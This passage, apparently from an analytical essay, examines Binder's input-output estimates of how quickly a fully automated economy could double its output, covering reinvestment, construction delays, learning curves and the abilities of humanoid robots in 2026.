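Several of these estimates agree on about a year, but their authors have influenced one another. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and the researcher Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of capital with value added. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt, and Davidson commented on drafts. Both estimates rely on the same US national accounts. Binder's model does the calculation much more thoroughly, so it is a good check on the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence.

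Binder also lists the researcher Carl Shulman, along with Davidson and Hadshar, among those who expect far faster growth than most economists do. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman argued that AI would accelerate software first, because better software can run at once on every existing chip, while a new chip design takes months to manufacture and doesn't improve the chips already in use. He also said that an earlier report by Davidson on AI progress had grown out of his own work. Shulman and Davidson's agreement about what happens after AI reaches human level is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

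Hanson's model is independent of this work, but its 18 months comes from falling computer prices, so it lends little support to a one-year doubling with fixed technology. Feynman's machinist-year and the energy calculation are better checks. The first starts from the price of machine tools and gives a year for a workshop run by one person. The second starts from physical quantities and gives between four months and three years for machinery in general. Together with the national accounts, they make a doubling time of decades look implausible for a fully automated industry that reinvests everything. The two calculations cannot distinguish one year from three, because that depends on suppliers, running hours and construction times, which they either omit or include only as guesses.

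## What do input-output tables say about the fastest possible doubling?

Binder's calculation includes the suppliers and running hours that the simpler estimates leave out. It uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods could grow at 0.61 per year and double in 1.1 years if labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now. Including the robots and computers that replace workers adds about a month. Running plants harder would bring the doubling time below a year. Changing the production methods might cut it to between four and eight months, though the shorter end depends on several guesses.

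These are maximum growth rates. They assume that owners reinvest all output, that methods stay fixed, and that the economy already has the mix of industries that lets it grow fastest, which the present American economy does not.

### What the tables record

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for another war. The Census Bureau still asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom. Assembling the answers takes years, so the latest full tables cover 2017.

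Binder needs two sets of figures for each industry. The first, A, covers what the industry uses up to make its product. For a carmaker, one entry in A is the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. The second, B, covers the equipment and buildings the industry must have in place. A carmaker's entries in B include the value of the presses and assembly halls it needs for each dollar of cars it makes in a year. To double its output permanently, the carmaker has to buy twice as much steel every year but buy the extra presses only once.

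Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output, and suppose that all of them grow at the same rate g. Then

x = Ax + gBx

The left side is everything the economy produces. Ax is the part that industries use up, and gBx is the new equipment they need in order to expand at rate g. Nothing is left for households or for export. Since equipment also wears out, Binder adds a third set of figures, D, for the replacements each industry needs every year:

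x = Ax + Dx + gBx

### An economy with two industries

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and energy, with no wear.

| Yearly output | Machines used up | Energy used up | Machines in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of machines | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One unit of energy | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |

Making a unit of energy uses 0.1 units of energy, so 0.9 units remain for the machine industry, which needs 0.2 units of energy to make each unit of machines. The economy therefore has to produce 2 units of energy for every 9 units of machines.

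Production uses up 0.9 of those 9 units of machines and leaves 8.1 for expansion. The machine industry has 4.5 units in place (9 × 0.5) and the energy industry has 8 (2 × 4), for a total of 12.5. Adding 8.1 units a year to a stock of 12.5 gives a growth rate of 0.65 per year, and the economy doubles in 1.07 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, 1.25 of the 8.1 units would go to replacing them, and doubling would take about 1.3 years.

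No other mix grows as fast. With 4 units of energy capacity for every 9 units of machines, half the power plants would stand idle. Growth would fall to 0.40 per year, because keeping that mix would still mean building more power plants. With too few power plants, some machine factories would have no energy.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem extends this to any number of industries. If every industry depends on every other, at least indirectly, there is exactly one growth rate at which all outputs are positive and everything balances. In real tables, some products, such as toys, are of no use to other industries, so they drop out of the fastest-growing mix.

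The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general theory. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes his model, in which each production process has fixed inputs and outputs, and only its scale can vary. The task is to find the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed its input. This rate also matters for economies that start with the wrong mix. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that the best long-run plan generally follows the path of fastest expansion, apart from an initial period of adjustment. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, because a driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach a motorway.

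A single supplier can also matter a lot in this example. If each unit of energy capacity needed 8 units of machines instead of 4, the doubling time would rise from 1.07 to 1.75 years, even though nothing about making machines had changed. If machine factories needed no machines at all, the economy would still take 0.68 years to double, because it would still have to equip the power plants.

### What the American figures give

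In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves the same equation for 398 industries. His equipment figures come from the national accounts, which divide each industry's capital into about 60 kinds, such as metalworking machinery, trucks and warehouses. He adds roads, water systems and publicly owned electric utilities, because private industry depends on them. These additions raise the model's capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

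He then varies utilisation, meaning how much of the time, and how fully, plants run. A factory that makes twice as much with the same equipment needs half as much equipment per unit of output, so its entries in B halve. Its entries in A stay the same, because a tonne of steel takes as much ore and electricity at night as by day. Binder compares four levels:

- At current utilisation, plants run as government surveys find them.
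- At full production, plants keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
- At emergency utilisation, plants run around the clock, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- At 168 hours a week, nothing ever stops. This is a theoretical ceiling.

The table gives the yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. The last two columns include the cost of the robots and computing that replace workers.

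| Utilisation | Free labour | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times the central cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full production | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

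Binder expects an automated economy to run somewhere between the emergency level and the ceiling, since robots could change tools and do repairs faster than people. The emergency level is the safer guide. To calculate the ceiling, he assumes that mines now run 46 hours a week, but that number comes from statistics on employees' working hours. Many large mines already run day and night with several crews, so they can add far fewer hours than he assumes.

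Harder use might also wear machines out faster, but Binder's main figures assume that it does not. If wear rose in proportion to output, the changes would be small: the emergency growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the ceiling about 9 points lower.

Other corrections matter more. Allowing for higher mining and fuel costs and for construction time lowers the emergency rate with robots included from 0.79 to 0.59 per year, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years.

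### The cost of replacing workers

Binder's central estimate is that a robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost nonstop, does the work of about four full-time employees who each cost $70,000 a year. Industries own their robots, so the robots count as equipment in B. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing. Industries buy this as a service from data centres, so it belongs in A.

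Binder bases the amount of computing on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion calculations per second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

At these prices, replacing workers takes up little of the economy. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent.

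A robot's six-week payback time therefore has little bearing on how fast the economy doubles. Even if robots and computing were free, making the payback time zero, the economy would take almost 14 months to double at current utilisation, because steelworks, power stations and machine tools need far more capital than robots do.

In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 per year at current utilisation and adds ten months to the doubling time. This contradicts his claim that such a rise would have no significant effect on growth. At those costs, the economy could double within a year only if every plant ran every hour of the week.

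Computing costs could be higher still. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so if it extends equally far in both directions, the top is a hundred times the central estimate. At the server rental price Binder assumes, the computing to replace one worker would cost about $1,100 a year at the central estimate and about $108,000 at the top of the range. The worker costs $70,000, so at the top of the range firms would keep the worker.

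Binder's definition of AGI excludes that case, because it requires AI to do human work at a competitive cost. Replying to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, but he did not expect this to last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. If he is right, his estimates apply to a time somewhat after AI first matches human workers, once it is also cheap.

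### The industries that would have to grow most

The fastest-growing economy would have a very different mix of industries from the present one. The table shows the main industries' shares of output in Binder's calculation with robots and computing at their central cost.

| Industry | Share now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
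| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together, these industries produce about a tenth of American output today and would produce over three-fifths in the fastest-growing mix. Machinery's share would rise sixteenfold. The exact shares are unreliable because they use today's prices, which would change greatly, but the shift towards heavy industry is clear.

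The mix also shows that AI would have to replace people in construction, machining, metalworking and the industries that supply them. As Binder points out, whether it can also replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to this growth rate.

### Do other countries give the same answer?

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 broad industries. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom. Ireland's growth rate of 1.14 is too high because multinationals record profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere, and the United Kingdom's 0.92 reflects a fault in the capital data. Growth rates for the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years.

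The United States also comes out at 0.54 in this comparison, against 0.61 in the detailed calculation. Binder attributes the difference to the broader categories, which average together industries that need very different amounts of capital, and he thinks finer tables would raise the other countries' results too. He may be right, but the two American calculations also use different sources for the capital stock, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the categories.

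The country results show that rich countries use roughly similar amounts of equipment per dollar of output, but not how fast any one of them could expand alone. The method assumes that a country could enlarge any industry it has, however small, without losing efficiency. Greece, at 0.51, does better than Germany, although Germany is a leading maker of machine tools and Greece imports most of its machinery.

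China is a serious omission because it has the world's largest manufacturing industry. Binder told a reader that he could not find reliable Chinese data. He expects a somewhat higher growth rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

### Faster production methods

American firms chose their present methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, and they had to accommodate human workers. An automated economy would use different methods, so Binder recalculated the maximum growth rate using other current or past methods. He starts from 0.68 per year, a doubling time of one year. This rate assumes emergency utilisation and the fastest building times anyone has achieved, and it includes the cost of robots.

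Binder is more confident about removing whatever exists only for people than about the other improvements, with good reason, because most of these cuts follow directly from automation. An automated mine, for example, needs no office block, canteen or payroll department. Most of the saving comes from offices, owned or rented, and from the services that manage staff. Binder also takes 10 per cent, a rough guess, off the cost of things like factories and trucks, which would no longer need locker rooms or cabs. Together these changes raise the growth rate to 0.88 and cut the doubling time to about nine months. The least certain cuts are to spending on lawyers and accountants, because an automated firm would still need contracts and audits.

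Better management adds much less. Binder expects a gain of 10 to 15 per cent from it, but he assumes that about half of this gain saves only labour. Saving labour barely affects growth once robots have made it cheap.

Building less durable equipment could have a larger effect. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work when it is a negligible part of the economy. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be better. The savings are limited for some structures, because a foundation has to carry its load and a power line has to carry its current even if they are needed only briefly. The argument for cheaper equipment is sound, but the size of the saving is a guess. Binder thinks that saving 10 per cent on every kind of capital is probably a conservative assumption. His larger savings rest on item-by-item estimates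 from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with no measurements behind them.

Industry could also use more labour and fewer machines. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage. He first estimates the effect with a standard economic formula for how readily firms replace capital with labour. Binder warns against taking the results too seriously, because the studies behind the formula measured responses to small wage differences and are a poor guide to a 92 per cent fall. With all four changes, the growth rate is 1.28 to 1.41 and the economy doubles in about six months.

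His other approach uses older American production methods. The maximum growth rate implied by the official tables has more than halved since 1947, because firms spent decades replacing workers with machines. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne of steel. With cheap robot labour, the older mill could be the better choice.

Binder models the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. Each uses only the methods of its own year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also relies on 1972 builders and law firms. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers. The islands can trade only goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. An optimisation program finds which island should make each good for the combined economy to grow fastest. Of the 398 products in the 2017 tables, 97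 are comparable with those in at least some of the older tables.

The growth rate is 1.12 per year, and doubling takes a little over seven months, if industry stops providing for people and the islands trade only the goods that Binder can compare most reliably, in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. With all 97 goods, better management and cheaper equipment, the rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84, and doubling takes less than five months.

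The old methods are better evidence than the formula because factories actually used them. But the comparison may understate how much equipment the 1947 methods needed, because after years of depression and war, American factories were probably running closer to capacity than in 2017. Binder then applies the same increase for spare capacity to every year, based on 2017 figures, so he may count part of the gain twice.

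Within the model, a doubling time of seven to nine months has reasonable support. An estimate of four or five months depends on old recipes for goods that are hard to compare across decades, and on Claude's estimates of how cheaply industry could build its equipment. Binder has also not recalculated the effect of poorer ores for these new methods.

### How reliable is the model?

Leontief's success with steel is some evidence that A, the table of what industries use up, stays accurate for several years. It is much weaker evidence about B. No large industrial economy has enlarged its stock of plant and equipment by close to 60 per cent in a year, so nobody has been able to test whether B's equipment figures would predict such growth correctly.

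One reason for doubt is that the equipment figures record depreciated values. A ten-year-old press may be worth a third of its original price and still stamp as many car doors, but a manufacturer that wants to expand has to buy a new press at full price. Suppose an industry's machines work perfectly for 20 years and then fail. If it has equal numbers of every age, their average value is half the price of a new one. Suppose also that each dollar of this depreciated value produces 70 cents of new capital a year and loses 10 cents to wear. Binder's method would give a growth rate of 0.60 and a doubling time of 1.2 years. But a dollar spent on new machines produces only 35 cents a year, so the true growth rate is 0.35 and doubling takes two years.

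This is an extreme case, because many machines produce less as they age. But Binder notes that much of the measured loss of value comes from obsolescence, not physical wear. He treats this as a reason to expect less replacement when technology stands still. It also means that the accounts undervalue old equipment that still works, so new plants would need more capital than the model allows.

Averaging can also hide shortages. Binder has purchases for 398 industries but capital figures for only about 70 larger groups, so he gives each industry the figure for its group. This treats chip factories, which need exceptionally expensive equipment, as average electronics plants. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that chips need too small a share of total capital for that, and that increasing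 the industry's production could make up for long delivery times. But he conceded that a shortage might be hidden within a larger sector and that he had not investigated this in detail.

The main calculation also assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. This probably makes the growth estimate too low, since firms could replace a scarce input with a cheaper one. The model assumes constant returns to scale too, but factories often become cheaper to build and run as volumes grow, while mines and power plants may have to use worse sites. For the first doubling or two, these effects will probably change the result less than the choice of utilisation level does.

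The model treats the United States as a closed economy that uses American methods to make everything it now imports. Those methods are hard to observe in industries that have moved much of their production overseas. An electronics company that designs products at home and has them made in Asia can report high revenue with few factories, so the industry appears to need less equipment than it does. The Irish figures have a more severe version of this problem.

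Measuring goods in dollars doesn't affect the calculated growth rate as long as the goods in each category are alike and every buyer pays the same price. If the price of energy tripled in the two-industry example, each unit of machines would use three times as many dollars of energy, but each dollar of energy would need only a third as much equipment to produce. The two changes cancel out, and the growth rate is still 0.65. But a dollar of steel can buy ordinary beams or a small amount of special alloy, and new factories may need more of the alloy than the average buyer does.

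### Possible or likely?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post about a podcast interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the input-output calculation, which assumes full automation. Records of what industries bought in 2017 can't show whether machines will ever do all the work. Binder argues that competition between firms and between countries would push them to build an automated economy and reinvest most of its output, but those are political and economic judgements, and the tables provide no evidence for them.

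Binder partly agrees, writing in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. He has better support for his claim that, with full automation, correcting errors in the physical data is unlikely to bring estimated growth down to its present pace. If 8 per cent of capital wears out each year, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.61 to 0.03 only if industry needed about six times as much equipment as the accounts show.

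## How long would the first doubling take, starting from today's economy?

The growth rates in the previous section apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States lacks that mix, so its first doubling would take longer than later ones. Binder modelled the change and found that electricity generation would double about four years after machines become able to do all the work, and double again in another two. Under other plausible assumptions about running hours, construction times and saving, the first doubling would take between about two and a half and seven years.

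### Why the first doubling is slower

The two-industry economy from the previous section grew fastest when it made 9 units of machines a year for every 2 units of energy. Suppose it starts with the same power plants but makes only 1 unit of machines a year. Production uses up 0.1 of that unit, and the remaining 0.9 would not build many power plants, because each unit of energy needs 4 units of machines in place.

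The quickest way to get more power plants is to build machine factories first. The machine industry has only 0.5 units of machines in place, so adding 0.9 a year makes it grow at a rate of 1.8 per year. It doubles in under five months and reaches 9 units after 1.2 years, during which energy capacity does not grow. The two industries then expand together, and energy capacity doubles every 1.07 years. Including the initial 1.2 years, its first doubling takes 2.3 years.

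The American economy starts in a similar position, because the few industries that make capital goods first have to enlarge themselves.

### Growing from a seed

Binder also gives a simpler calculation. Investors divert a share s of present output Y into an automated sector, which starts from nothing, reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. Its capital K changes at the rate

dK/dt = gK + sY

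so after t years

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, whose output Binder treats as constant. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K = kY, which gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Private investment is about 18 per cent of American GDP, and about 13 per cent of GDP goes into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing. Binder takes 13 per cent as a rough upper limit for s. With k at 3 and g at 0.6, the formula gives 4.5 years, close to his figure of about five. If investors diverted only 0.1 per cent of GDP, it would give 12.5 years, against his figure of about twelve. A seed 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years, because each halving of the seed adds about one doubling time, here 14 months.

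The formula has two faults that partly cancel out. First, it assumes that the new sector needs $3 of capital per dollar of output, as the present economy does when houses and shops are counted. But a sector that grows at 0.6 per year by reinvesting everything must produce 60 cents of new capital a year for each dollar of capital it has, so it needs only about $1.67 of capital per dollar of output. Correcting this shortens the first doubling to 3.6 years.

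On the other hand, most of today's investment replaces things that wear out, so diverting all of it would shrink the old economy. If 4 per cent of GDP were left to divert after replacement, the doubling would take 5.4 years even with the lower capital requirement. Five years is a reasonable answer for such a simple model, but the model doesn't account for which goods the new sector can buy.

### Following 71 industries

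Binder's fuller model accounts for this. It divides the economy into 71 industries because the calculation is too slow with the 398 in his earlier model. The coarser grouping lowers the maximum growth rate slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53 per year at present running hours.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. New plant can be built only from the goods left after industries have used up their inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. The planner aims to finish with the largest possible economy that has its industries in the proportions that grow fastest. The turnpike theorem implies that the exact aim makes little difference over a long enough period.

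Binder holds consumption at its present level, since the planner would otherwise stop making food and medicine to build machines sooner. He also holds net exports fixed, so existing trade continues but the United States has to make all the additional machines itself.

The table shows how many years utilities (electricity, gas and water) take to reach two, four and eight times their present output. New plants start work immediately in these cases.

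| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present running hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, present running hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, emergency running hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computing adds only about two months to the first doubling. Running plants around the clock saves almost two years, because existing machine factories can immediately start making more machines. By the third doubling, the economy is growing at nearly its maximum rate.

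With emergency running hours, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Binder's estimate of about four years fits two cases. In one, shown in the table's second row, plants keep their current hours and construction takes no time. In the other, plants run around the clock and new capital takes half a year on average to start producing, which lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 to 4.1 years. Binder calculates delays only for round-the-clock plants. If a half-year delay also added 1.7 years at current running hours, utilities would take about six years to double.

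### How far to trust the model

A planner who knows every industry's needs years in advance makes no bad investments, whereas real investors would build too many of some factories and too few of others. They would also compete with households. Binder expects them to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive. In the model, consumers get exactly what they get now, whatever happens to prices.

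Grouping industries also matters more here than it did for the steady growth rate, and it probably makes the modelled first doubling too short. With 71 industries, all machinery is a single product, so a tractor factory in the model can make machine tools. An economy that has already reached the fastest-growing mix has enough of each kind of factory, but today's economy may have very few of the kind it needs most.

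The trade assumption has the opposite effect. An American boom could import machine tools from Germany, Japan and China, unless those governments wanted the machines at home. The world cannot import, but it starts with a more suitable mix of industries than the United States. China alone, for example, makes about half the world's steel.

Binder points out that his starting date is also artificial. Investors might hesitate at first, and the first automated builders would still be learning, so early projects would take longer. But industry would probably have been shifting towards robots and machinery for years before full automation. If AI had already helped human workers expand the machinery industry, part of the first doubling would have happened before his starting date.

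His claim that energy output can't double within two years is a little too strong. The planner maximises the size of the whole economy at the end of the period, and energy output doubles as a by-product. A planner who only wanted more electricity soon could build power plants earlier and accept slower growth afterwards.

### Could old buildings and machines speed things up?

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed capital. Much of it is in housing, offices, shops and hospitals, which a fast-growing industrial economy would need far less of. Binder lets the planner demolish any of this capital and recover some fraction of the construction work, machinery and electronics that went into it. Even recovering everything, which is unrealistic, would bring the first doubling only a few months sooner.

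Most existing capital is in use, so scrapping it would lower living standards. Much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building a factory.

Binder also finds a negligible gain from letting households postpone purchases of durable goods such as cars. He puts these purchases at less than 2 per cent of consumption, but in the official accounts they are about a tenth of consumer spending. Imports and retailers' margins explain some of the gap, but postponing purchases might still help more than he found. Converting car factories helped the United States in the Second World War.

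### How much would people reinvest?

If consumption stays fixed while output grows, a growing share of output is reinvested. In Binder's model with emergency running hours, that share passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. He doubts that any real economy would do this for so long.

He therefore tries two alternatives. Utilities take 2.4 years to double if consumption does not grow, and 3.2 years if it grows rapidly after a one-year pause. The pause is necessary because several industries now sell consumers everything they can spare, so they have to expand before they can supply more.

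The other alternative limits the share of GDP that goes into investment, including the replacement of worn-out capital. Consumption never falls below its present level. The table shows how many years the first doubling of utilities takes, and then the second, again with emergency running hours.

| Highest share invested | No construction delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
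| 70 per cent or more | 2.4, then about 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | about 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

From these results Binder concludes that the first doubling would take roughly four to five years. That requires people to invest considerably more than Americans do now. At an investment rate of 20 per cent, close to the present rate, the first doubling takes just under six years with no construction delay, and a half-year delay would probably bring it to about seven.

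Saving also affects how much faster the second doubling is than the first. If people invest half or more of output and new plant takes time to build, the second doubling takes about half as long as the first. If they invest 30 per cent, it takes about three-quarters as long with no construction delay and about three-fifths as long with a half-year delay. The speed-up is smaller at 30 per cent because limited saving continues to hold back growth after the mix of industries has improved.

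An investment share of 50 per cent would be high but not far outside historical experience. China has invested over 40 per cent of its GDP for most of this century, and munitions alone took about 31 per cent of American output in 1944. In both cases the government pushed hard for this spending.

Binder calculates that once the economy has the right mix, it would double every 20 months if half of output were reinvested, or every ten months if all of it were. These figures leave out poorer ores and construction delays. Including them raises the doubling time to 2.3 years with half of output reinvested and 1.2 years with all of it reinvested.

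Economists often estimate how much people would choose to save with a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey devised in 1928. People can consume now or invest and consume more later. They care less about a later benefit, by a discount rate ρ, and they value an extra dollar less as they become richer. A number called θ measures how quickly that value falls: if θ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if θ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. The best growth rate is

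(g − ρ) / θ

where g is the growth rate with full reinvestment. With ρ at 0.1 and θ at 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 falls to about 0.32, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. People would reinvest about 55 per cent of the output left after replacing worn-out capital.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts θ between 1 and 2, citing a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. Over that range, the doubling time varies from 1.4 to 2.8 years. The discount rate, ρ, could matter more. If people thought war or another disaster was likely to destroy their investments, ρ might be 0.3, and the doubling time would be 3.6 years with θ at 1.5.

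These estimates of θ come from a world where investments typically return a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how people would respond to returns of 60 per cent. Binder leaves Ramsey's model out of his model of the transition, partly because the calculation is hard and partly because he sees no good reason to trust any particular theory of saving in such unusual conditions.

The time to the first doubling would also depend on who owned the machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower workers' share of income. If a few companies received most of the income, their owners could hardly consume it all, so they would probably reinvest a great deal. If governments taxed that income to support people who had lost their jobs, more of it would be consumed.

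### Would rivalry force countries to reinvest?

Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment above the level Ramsey's model suggests. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would find it hard to accept falling this far behind.

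This example assumes that both countries already have the fastest-growing mix. Extreme saving would gain them much less during the first doubling. In Binder's results, a country that limited investment to 50 per cent of output would double its energy supply only about two months later than one with no limit, while a 30 per cent limit would delay the doubling by more than a year. Rivalry would therefore give governments a strong reason to raise investment well above its present level, but little reason at first to go far beyond half of output.

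Binder writes that being two years ahead in an economy that doubles every year means producing four times as much. The lead would be smaller at the start, because energy output in his model does not even double in the first two years after full automation.

A different objection, from a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, was that industry makes things because somebody eventually wants them, so growth should depend on how fast demand rises. Nobody wants a new car every other day, the reader said. Another commenter replied that whoever controlled the factories could keep building for an arms race, or to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first reader answered that these were special cases, not a normal extension of today's economy.

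Lack of demand could slow later doublings but is unlikely to slow the first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But people without wages could buy those goods only if they owned some of the machines or received support from those who did.

Governments could also try to prevent the expansion. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it but thinks that stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned automated factories, companies would build them in another. If the United States gave them up, China might not, and even an agreement between the two would not bind other countries. In his seed calculation, a sector that starts with a thousandth of GDP can still match the whole economy in about twelve years, so a ban that let even a small project through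 would only delay the expansion. But the calculation assumes that the project can buy whatever machines and materials it needs, and an effective embargo would slow it greatly.

Delay is much easier to achieve than a permanent ban, and a delay of several years matters a great deal for the first doubling. American power grids already face such delays. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that a large technology company can design and build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, while a new high-voltage line routinely takes seven to ten years or more because of permits, routing, environmental reviews and lawsuits. Companies with a lot of money at stake have not been able to remove these obstacles, and a line that crosses several states can't be moved to the most welcoming one.

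A government in a military race might suspend such rules, while one whose voters are angry about electricity prices and lost jobs might tighten them. Binder's four-to-five-year estimate includes ordinary construction delays but no long wait for permission to build.

### How soon would learning speed up later doublings?

All these figures assume fixed technology, but costs would fall as manufacturers gained experience. If capital cost half as much to build, the same output would buy twice as much of it, and the growth rate would roughly double. Davidson and Hadshar therefore ask how many times production has to double before costs halve. They collected these estimates from other industries:

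| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer and other hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

Their range of one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles rests on this evidence. If the growth rate doubled every three doublings, each doubling would take about a fifth less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 1.2 years, five doublings would then take 4.0 years, compared with 6.0 at a constant growth rate. They would take 2.3 years if costs halved with every doubling, and 4.6 years if costs took five doublings to halve.

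The evidence for this range is weak, and Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data for robots. The single robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment company that did not publish its raw data. Several of the other ranges extend to ten doublings, and at that value learning would shorten the six years by less than one year. The figures for the whole economy, agriculture and computer chips come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress with research effort, not with output. Their figures apply to an industrial explosion only if research grows with output.

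Future gains from experience may also be smaller than past ones. Many factories became cheaper to run because they needed fewer workers, and full automation would already have made that saving.

Learning would also reduce costs unevenly, because costs tend to fall with the total number of units ever made. Manufacturers have made so few humanoid robots that the total could double ten times within a few years, but doubling the tens of billions of tonnes of steel ever made would take far longer. Robots could therefore become much cheaper during the first doubling while steelworks and power plants changed little. In Binder's model, even free robots and computing would bring the first doubling of utilities forward by only about two months. Construction, the largest industry in his fastest-growing mix, has the least encouraging record. American builders have achieved little or no productivity growth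 since about 1970, despite decades of added experience.

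## What if some of the work cannot be automated?

All the fast estimates assume that machines can do every job in making more machines. Robots are still far from that. In late 2026, humanoid robots load parts and move containers in some factories, often at less than half the speed of a person. But a first doubling does not require complete automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could in principle grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, as long as people could move to the remaining tasks. The biggest risk is that those tasks would be in skilled trades that take years to learn, especially in the industries that would have to grow most.

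### What robots can do in late 2026

Robot arms have welded and painted cars for decades, but engineers have to program their movements in advance. Humanoids use AI to adjust to what they see, and they fit into workplaces designed for people.

The jobs humanoid robots do reliably are simple and repetitive. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture (Assembly Magazine, 2025). Figure, the manufacturer, reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, or about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that the robots did only this operation throughout, while the people around them switched between tasks and dealt with anything unusual.

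Reliability on a single task can improve quickly. Xiaomi's humanoid loads nuts on an electric-car production line, and its success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March 2026 to 98 per cent in July, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). People succeed about 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt still takes 76 seconds, as it did in March, the robot now fails about once an hour instead of once every 13 minutes. At that pace, a person would fail about once every two hours. Xiaomi has not said how often people had to step in. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible panels and folding empty containers, the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

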